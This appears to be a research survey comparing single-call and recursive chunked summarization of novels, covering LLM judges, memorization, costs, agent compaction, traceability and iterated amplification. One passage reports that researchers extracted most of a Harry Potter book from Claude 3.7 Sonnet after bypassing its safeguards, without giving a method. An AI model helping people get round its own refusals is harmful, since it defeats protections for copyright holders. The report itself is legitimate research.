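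The model receives the whole book and one claim, and decides whether the claim is true. Each true claim is paired with a false one, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. A model that always answered "false" would get half of the claims right but get no credit. Random guessing would get both claims in a pair right a quarter of the time.

The pairs also expose answers that are right for the wrong reason. One model rejected the true claim about Nusis, giving the incorrect reason that the key had not come from a wooden chest. It then rejected the false claim, which mentions the same chest, without raising that objection. If the claims had been scored separately, the model would have earned credit for the second.

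| Model | Pairs right (%) | True claims accepted (%) | False claims rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4 | 82.2 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 55.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2 | 57.2 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2 | 51.7 | 78.1 |

The models did not all attempt the same pairs, partly because some books were too long for them and the Gemini models refused about 48 percent of the requests. On 354 pairs that all six attempted, the ranking was the same. None of the open models did better than chance. Readers who checked 152 claims agreed with 148 of the labels, or 97.4 percent. That rate is for single claims, so the rate for pairs would be slightly lower.

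The last two columns matter for anyone who uses these models as judges. Suppose that 90 of 100 claims in a set of summaries are true. At the rates in the table, Claude 3 Opus would approve about 78 of the 100 claims and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 51. The summaries would be the same, but one study would report a much higher rate of faithfulness than the other. Faithfulness scores from different judges are therefore not comparable. (Readers wrote the NoCha claims for a difficult test, so the gap might be smaller on ordinary summaries.)

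Accuracy also depended on how much of the book was needed to check a claim. Karpinska and colleagues had readers classify 121 of the pairs and found that almost half required reasoning about the whole book. On average, the six models in the table got 59.8 percent of pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6 percent when it took a longer passage, and 41.6 percent when it took the whole book. The models also did worse on fantasy and science fiction (38.8 percent) than on historical novels (56.4 percent).

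Irrelevant text made the task harder for some models. With collections of short stories, the researchers could supply either the one story a claim was about or the whole collection, which averaged about 129,000 tokens. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models were fairly stable. But giving the judge only selected passages can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o got 49.7 percent of pairs right with 50 retrieved excerpts, compared with 55.8 percent with the full text, and the excerpts were much less useful for claims about the whole book than for claims about a sentence or two.

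*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score on the NoCha leaderboard in February 2025, at 67.4 percent. That was clearly better than GPT-4o but still far below human readers. Several generations of models have followed o1-preview, so its score is a poor guide to the judges available now.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

*LongNovel* (2026) tests more recent judges on whole summaries instead of single claims. Its test set has 600 summaries of text from Chinese novels and BookSum chapters. The source texts are about 16,000 tokens long for 200 of the summaries, 32,000 for another 200, 64,000 for 100, and 100,000 for the remaining 100. At every length, half of the summaries contain serious errors.

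The errors are of eight types: wrong people, places or organizations; wrong numbers; wrong relationships; statements turned into their opposites; altered events; events in the wrong order; wrong causes; and invented events. Humans wrote some of the faulty summaries, and a model then inserted errors into them. Others contain mistakes a model made while summarizing.

The judge reads the text and the summary and gives a score from 0 to 5. Any score below 3 counts as a rejection. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound summaries the judge accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Guessing would score about 0.5.

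| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.775 | 0.735 | 0.640 | 0.680 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |

The paper concludes that judges get worse as the text gets longer. This is true of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two older DeepSeek models, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did slightly better on the longest texts than on the shortest. GPT-5.2's decline is uncertain because the two groups with the longest texts have only 100 summaries each. GPT-5.2's 95 percent confidence interval at 100,000 tokens runs from 0.65 to 0.82, which includes its score at 16,000 tokens.

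Even the best judge was wrong about one summary in six. The true figure could be somewhat different, because models also helped decide which summaries counted as faulty. Models wrote about 230 of the 600 summaries. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 graded these, and Gemini 3 Flash then made the final decision. A judge that makes the same mistakes as those three models could therefore score too high. Two people checked 204 of the test summaries.

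*LongNovel* also tests whether splitting the task helps the judge. The program cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and matched each piece with a section of the novel. The judge rechecked any rejected piece against the full novel. A summary passed only if every piece passed.

With GPT-5.2, splitting raised the score from 0.81 to 0.83 at 64,000 tokens and from 0.74 to 0.75 at 100,000, differences of only one or two summaries in 100. With DeepSeek-v3, it lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.51 and from 0.67 to 0.50, so the judge was doing no better than guessing. (The paper's text gives 0.53 instead of 0.51.)

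Splitting can fail this badly because the errors accumulate. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of true pieces, even after the second check, a completely faithful summary of twenty pieces would pass only 36 percent of the time. DeepSeek-v3's results improved with larger pieces, which require fewer decisions, as we would expect if errors accumulate.

Training on *LongNovel*'s own examples helped much more than splitting did, raising the small model Qwen3-8B's score from 0.48 to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens. But success on artificial errors may not carry over to real ones. Pham and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims that a model had written from chapter outlines. Its accuracy rose from 27.9 to 76.0 percent on similar pairs, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on NoCha's mostly human-written pairs. Pham and colleagues explain that NoCha's claims often depend on details that an outline omits.

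### How a judge can favour one method

The judges' weaknesses affect the two methods unequally. In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2 detected 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the events in the wrong order. These figures may understate how often it rejected summaries with these errors, since it could reject one for a different error. A judge that misses errors in the order of events would hide one of the clearest advantages that readers in *FABLES* found in the summaries made from large chunks.

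A judge that checks each sentence against a short passage may also favour chunked summaries. A single page can support "Lorne borrows a can of lamp oil", and a model that reads ten pages at a time is likely to write many such sentences. "Ines resents her brother for years" needs support from the whole novel. If summarizing the book in a single call produces more sentences like that, the judge will reject more true sentences. This would fit Ou and Lapata's AlignScore results, which were best for summaries built only from passages of the book.

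One way to make the judge's task easier is to choose in advance which passage it will check a summary against. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* does this with a system called HAMLET. GPT-4o lists the important facts in a 4,000-token chunk of a novel and writes a question about them. The model under test reads the whole novel and answers in a short summary. GPT-4o then checks the summary against the chunk and the list of facts.

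The HAMLET study reports over 90 percent agreement with three expert annotators. Agreement can be misleading when most claims are true. In Kim and colleagues' test, a judge that accepted every claim would have agreed with 90 percent of the labels. But for the step that filters the facts, the HAMLET study reports acceptances and rejections separately, and both were right about 96 percent of the time. Checking against a short passage can evidently be reliable when the question comes from that passage. The sentences of an ordinary book summary are not already matched to passages in the book, and some do not correspond to any single passage.

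### Summaries from memory

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* tests how well models can summarize famous books without being given the text. The 25 works range from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each one five times from the title and author alone, and five times with the full text supplied in a single call. The full-text prompt included an instruction not to use prior knowledge of the book.

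Both models then acted as judges. They compared every remembered summary of a book with every full-text summary by the same model, which made 25 pairs, and chose the more complete summary in each pair. Scores range from −25, if the full-text summary won every time, to 25, if the remembered one did.

The full text won on average, whichever model wrote the summaries and whichever judged them. Many books scored below −20. But memory won for some of them:

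- *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the full text won, with scores from −3 to −25.
- *Ulysses* had positive scores in most conditions, though they changed considerably with the randomness setting.
- *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 with some combinations of writer and judge.

The paper suggests that summaries of *The Count of Monte Cristo* written from memory avoid the difficulty models have with the middle of long inputs. That may be right for such a long book, but *Hamlet* is short, so length cannot explain every case. Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were flawed in a simpler way, because they tended to go through the work section by section and some were incomplete although they had not reached the output limit.

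These scores measure how complete a summary seemed, not whether it was true. The judges saw the two summaries but not the book, so they could count an invented scene as extra information. This matters because Hicke and colleagues found that remembered summaries can include sentences that match no chapter of the book. The memory study's researchers did read some summaries of the four unusual works, and they generally agreed with the judges.

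GPT-4.1 favoured remembered summaries more than Gemini did, even when Gemini had written them. The published prompt puts the remembered summary first, so a preference for whichever summary comes first could also have affected the scores.

Models may also have relied on memory when they were given the full text. A prompt cannot reliably make a model ignore what it remembers of *Hamlet*, so the study effectively compares memory alone with memory and text together. Adding the text usually helped, but the study cannot show how much of a full-text summary came from the text.

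### Renamed characters and extracted books

Changing the names in a novel doesn't always prevent a model from using its memory. When Wu and colleagues did this with a Harry Potter book, their model still drew on information it had memorized about the series. InfiniteBench also renames the characters in its novels, but when Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts, it recognized the originals and identified the changed names.

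Some models have stored far more than the plot. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues ran experiments in 2025 in which they gave commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any. GPT-4.1 produced only 4.0 percent before it refused to continue, so its low figure may reflect the refusal more than a lack of memorization.

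A model that can recite a novel doesn't necessarily rely on memory when given the text. Pham and colleagues tested models on claims about well-known books from Project Gutenberg, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Models that had not been fine-tuned for the task were no more accurate on books they had probably seen in training. These claims were about particular events, though, and memory may help more with a general account of the plot, which study guides and encyclopedias repeat many times.

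### Which method benefits from memory

Suppose *The Customs Shed* were a famous novel with several study guides. In a single call, the model would probably recognize it within a few pages. It could then write much of the summary from its memory of the guides, including the middle parts it might otherwise have neglected. A reader would credit the long context window, even though much of the summary came from training. If the reference summary came from one of those guides, the model could also raise its ROUGE score by repeating the guide's wording. Chang and colleagues avoided BookSum because of such memorization.

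Memorization could help recursive summarization just as much. When summarizing chapter four, a model that has memorized the novel's ending can recognize that Lorne's can of lamp oil matters, even though nothing in the chapter shows it. It could also identify "she" in a passage that never gives a name, and correct a misunderstanding when merging the summaries. The main structural weakness of chunking is missing context, which a memorized plot supplies. Tests on famous books may therefore make small chunks look safer than they are.

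The recursive method gives the model more chances to use what it remembers about a book, but each chunk prompt covers only a few pages, which leaves less room for a remembered account of the whole plot. It is uncertain which effect is larger. Using the same model for both methods does not remove the problem, since memory can help one method more than the other. A better test would run both methods on famous novels and on new ones, and check whether the gap between the two methods' scores changed.

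Many of the direct comparisons used old books. *Chain of Agents* and *NexusSum* reported much higher scores with chunking on BookSum, whose texts and study guides have been online for years. Ou and Lapata also found higher scores with merging on books published after 2022, so memorization of classics is unlikely to fully explain the advantage. But Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and its training data may have included some of those newer books.

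Memorization can also affect the judges. A judge that has memorized *Pride and Prejudice* can reject a false claim about Darcy without finding the relevant passage. It may then seem much better at reading long texts than it is, and its accuracy on classics would not show how well it can judge a summary of a novel published last month.

### How long a new book stays new

The usual remedy is to test models on books that came out after their training. BooookScore, *FABLES* and NoCha all tried to do this, and HAMLET mostly used novels published after January 2025. One result from Kim and colleagues suggests that the remedy worked for the models of the time. When GPT-4 Turbo judged claims about seven novels without the text, it rejected about 80 percent of the false claims and about 82 percent of the true ones, so it evidently had no useful memory of the books.

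Each collection is safe from memorization only for models whose training ended before the books appeared. Models from late 2026 could have trained on every novel in *FABLES* and NoCha, and possibly on those in HAMLET. A book can therefore stop being a useful test within a year or two. The summaries, reviews and study guides that follow publication may matter more than the novel itself, because a model can learn directly from them what the plot is and which parts are important.

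Publishing a test can also speed up the process. Kim and colleagues published their summaries and labels for other researchers to use, so a later model may have trained on thousands of statements about the 26 books, each marked true or false. Karpinska and colleagues kept most of NoCha private and released only a sample about classics. In November 2024 they added 164 pairs from 13 more books, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. Keeping the claims private makes the test useful for longer, but outsiders cannot inspect most of them, and only the NoCha team can test new models on them.

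Testing on new books also makes it harder to measure progress. If researchers test a 2024 model on novels from 2024 and a 2026 model on novels from 2026, the second set may be easier. If they use the old novels for both, the newer model may have memorized them. They can avoid both problems by running the older model on the new books too, as long as its developer still offers it.

A model may already know something about a new novel that belongs to a series, as OpenAI's summary of the *Hunger Games* prequel showed. Several of the novels in *FABLES* are part of a series. A stand-alone novel by a new author would be safer, though fewer potential annotators would have read it.

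Before running an expensive comparison, researchers can check whether a book is unsuitable because the model learned its contents in training. They can ask the model to summarize the book from the title and author alone, and to judge true and false claims about it without the text. If the model describes the plot correctly or does better than chance on the claims, it has learned at least some of the book's contents. Failing both tests is less conclusive, because the first chapter may prompt recall even when the title does not.

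## What each method costs to run and to check

Either method can now summarize a novel for a few dollars at most, but checking the summary against the book takes a person hours. Recursive summarization usually costs more to run because the model also has to write and reread the intermediate summaries, but those summaries can make some errors easier to trace.

### The price of one novel

Suppose a system summarizes *The Customs Shed* in thirty chunks and shortens the text fivefold at every step. The model reads the novel's 120,000 tokens and writes 24,000 tokens of chunk summaries. It merges those five at a time into six summaries totalling 4,800 tokens, then merges the six into a final summary of 960. Altogether it makes 37 calls, reads 148,800 tokens and writes 29,760. Each level is a fifth as long as the one below, so however many levels a longer book needs, the reading never exceeds

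1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25

times the length of the book. With tenfold compression, the limit is 1.11 times.

A single call reads 120,000 tokens and writes 960. The table compares the costs in dollars, using list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. It also includes a system that summarizes each half of the novel in 960 tokens and merges the two summaries.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Single call | Two halves | Thirty chunks |
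|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1.25 | $1.36 | $2.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.50 | $0.55 | $1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.25 | $0.27 | $0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, or $0.50 for long prompts | $0.50, or $2.50 for long prompts | $0.062 | $0.014 | $0.030 |

For the first three models, summarizing a book in thirty chunks costs about 2.4 times as much as summarizing it in a single call. Most of the difference comes from the extra output tokens, for which both companies charge five times as much as for input tokens. Using two large chunks adds little output, so it costs about 9 percent more than a single call.

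The order reverses for Haiku because Anthropic charges five times as much per token once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. For Astra, OpenAI charges twice as much per input token and 1.5 times as much per output token when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. One novel stays below that threshold, but a 300,000-token trilogy would cost $6.07 in a single call and $3.16 in two halves.

These figures exclude the instructions in each prompt and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Google Cloud charges the same rate for reasoning as for the answer, $12 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning in every call, 37 calls would add $0.89 and a single call would add $0.02. The real gap could be smaller, because a model might reason for longer about a whole novel than about ten pages.

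Supplying earlier summaries as background also adds input tokens. If every chunk call includes all the earlier chunk summaries, the second call includes one and the thirtieth includes 29. Across all the calls, these summaries add 348,000 tokens, almost three times the length of the novel, which would cost $1.39 at Opus 5.5's full price. Prompt caching, in which the provider stores text the model has already processed, can remove most of this cost. Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price when Opus 5.5 reuses stored text within a few minutes.

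OpenAI's 2021 system had room for only about 1,300 tokens of earlier summaries beside each passage, but summarizing the passages alone could still require it to process about three times the length of the book.

Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait. The thirty chunk calls could go in one batch, the six merges in another and the final merge in a third. Incremental updating would need thirty batches, one after another, because each call depends on the one before.

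Chunking also reduces comparisons between pairs of tokens, here to about 1/24 of the 7.2 billion in a single call. The rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so chunking reduces total computation by a much smaller share. For its other recent models, Anthropic charges the same per token for a 900,000-token prompt as for a 9,000-token one, so customers don't pay directly for the extra comparisons.

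### Texts that are too long for one call

Texts longer than the context window still need chunking. Astra, for example, accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, enough for seven novels the length of *The Customs Shed* but not eight.

Some texts also keep growing while the model works on them. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task using tools such as a web browser, adds every result to a running record. Many systems use compaction, periodically replacing the older part of this record with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons: the record has to fit in the context window, and the model's responses get worse as a conversation grows.

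Compaction raises the same problem as the lamp oil in chapter four, because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that wrote code and searched the web. One agent had three candidate answers to a question, but the summary dropped the correct one, so the agent never checked it. Omissions like this caused roughly 90 percent of the failures the paper attributed to compaction. Writing the summaries also took 26 to 44 percent of total running time.

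Chen and colleagues address this by letting the agent continue with the full record while another call writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for its next few steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points, partly because at least 88 percent of errors first affected the agent within three steps. A developer could add a similar check to incremental updating by comparing each compressed summary with the next chunk, but a clue that becomes important twenty chapters later would still be lost.

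### Hours of reading

OpenAI's labellers took on average more than 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues calculate that this is over 50 times as long as a single step of recursive summarization takes. In the time labellers needed for 100,000 single-step summaries and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Labellers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary, and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage, which spread the reading time over several comparisons and brought the total to about 1.8 minutes per comparison.

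This saves time in training because the labellers judge only a sample of steps from each book. Checking every step behind one summary would take longer than reading the book. An average book has about 200 passages, each taking 2.5 minutes to read and another 1.5 minutes to judge its summary, so checking the passage summaries alone would take over 13 hours.

Even annotators who already knew the books cost $40 per summary in *FABLES*, 80 times the price of summarizing *The Customs Shed* with Opus 5.5 in a single call.

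### Tracing a sentence to its source

Recursive summarization makes it quicker to check a particular sentence in a summary. Suppose a reader doubts the statement in the final summary of *The Customs Shed* that Tomas burned down the warehouse. The reader looks for it in the six summaries merged last, then in the five chunk summaries used to write the relevant one, and finally in the ten pages that the relevant chunk summary covers. This means reading at most 12,800 tokens, about a tenth of the novel's length. OpenAI listed traceability among the advantages of its system and published an online tool for exploring sample summaries in this way.

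Tracing can also show which call made the mistake. If the chunk summary mentions only that the police arrested Tomas, and the merged summary states that he set the fire, the error came from the merge. A developer could then change only the merging prompt.

Wu and colleagues claim this advantage only for a "relatively isolated fact". A sentence about Ines's resentment of her brother might draw on a dozen chunk summaries, and no single page would show whether it was true. A trace can also end at a page that seems to confirm the error. The prosecutor at Tomas's trial may describe in detail how Tomas set the fire, while the confession that contradicts this is in a different chunk, which the reader has no reason to open. Readers cannot trace omissions, because there is no sentence to start from.

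The labellers who trained OpenAI's model judged each summary only against its direct input, without tracing statements back to the book. A false statement in a chunk summary could therefore pass every later check, and only somebody who had read the novel would notice it.

Labellers were instructed in their guidelines to mark uncertainty in square brackets, for example with "[maybe]". If the model had learned to write "[maybe]" beside the marriage proposal in its summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, the summary would at least have carried a warning into the merging step, though the model would first have had to detect the ambiguity.

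Traceability also depends on keeping the intermediate text readable. OpenAI now offers compaction for agents, but the result is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable". If an agent goes wrong after compaction, its developer can't read the compacted record to find out what is missing.

### Citations as an aid to checking

A single call produces no intermediate summaries to search, but a user can ask the model to cite a passage for each statement. Citations would make some false claims much easier to reject. If a summary says that Ines visits her brother in prison, a reader can turn to the cited page and see whether it describes a visit, instead of searching the whole novel for one.

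If the cited page does not support a claim, the claim may still be true, because the citation may be wrong. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that citations fully supported only 15.0 percent of the sentences in answers from Google's Gemini. The paper recommends citing sources for each claim within a sentence, since one citation may support only part of the sentence. These answers were not book summaries, and newer models may cite more accurately. But Llama 3.1 also seems to have had trouble citing passages from novels in Ou and Lapata's work.

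*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* measured whether citations were accurate, but not whether they helped people notice errors. *HoT* (2025) provides some evidence on this from a related technique, in which the model highlights the facts in a question that its answer relies on. Participants judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were correct, across 120 answers with highlights and 120 without. With highlights, they took about 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25 percent less time than without.

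Saving time is useful only if people still catch the errors, and *HoT* cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. The texts were also far shorter than a novel. To support a claim about a theme, a model would have to cite many pages, and even if they all supported it, a reader could not tell whether the model had left out pages that contradicted it.

Chunked systems can also supply evidence with their summaries. Ou and Lapata's best version includes sentences from the book at each merge, so a reader could compare a statement with the original wording at every level. They tested whether this improved the summaries, but not whether it made them easier to check.

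The model can also check each statement against the whole book. Rereading *The Customs Shed* for twenty statements with Opus 5.5 would cost $9.60 without caching, or about $0.48 with caching once the provider had stored the text. That is far cheaper than a human reader, but the automatic judges tested so far have missed many false claims.

### Training one model to replace the whole procedure

OpenAI's book summarizer was partly a test of iterated amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano, one of the summarizer's developers, had proposed with two colleagues in 2018. The method is meant for tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. It starts with a model that can do only small tasks. To do a larger one, a person divides it into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies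 can do more together than the model can do alone.

In the next step, distillation, a new model learns to produce the combined answer by itself. Copies of this model can then help with larger tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the first model can summarize ten pages. A person can use ten copies of it to summarize a hundred pages, and a second model learns to write such summaries directly. The person then uses three copies of the second model to summarize all 300 pages of *The Customs Shed*, and a third model learns to do that directly. The third model summarizes the novel in a single call, although nobody had to read the whole book to train it.

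Wu and colleagues call their system an instance of iterated amplification, with two differences from the general method. It divides every book by a fixed rule, whereas that method lets a person or a model decide how to divide the task. It also begins training on the smallest tasks instead of using the whole tree of summaries from the start.

Wu and colleagues did not carry out the distillation step, so their model still had to go through every level to summarize a book. Distillation would have required a model with a very large context window. They also expected distillation to save little, because most of the computation goes into summarizing the original passages, which the distilled model would also have to read.

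Today's long-context models can do what the distilled model was supposed to do, but this does not show that distillation works, because there is no public evidence that anyone trained them to reproduce a recursive system's summaries. Developers do not fully disclose their training methods, but much of the training consists of predicting enormous amounts of text, which probably include novels and their study guides.

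These models can produce a good summary of a novel in a single call, but their success doesn't show whether people can teach a model to write one by judging only small steps. That question matters most for tasks where, unlike with famous novels, the training data contains no good answers.

A direct test would be to train a long-context model on a recursive system's final summaries, then have people who know the books compare the two systems' summaries. The new model might learn the old system's mistakes. If the recursive summaries always omitted clues like the lamp oil, the new model would learn to omit them too, even with the whole novel in its context window. Distillation would also remove the intermediate summaries used to trace errors.

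No one appears to have published such a test for summarization. Saxena and colleagues trained a model on complete books, but used summaries written by people. Pham and colleagues came closer by training a model to judge claims about whole books. They took the training claims from chapter outlines, so the training relied on condensed versions of the books, as distillation from a recursive summarizer would. The gains carried over only partly to claims written by people.
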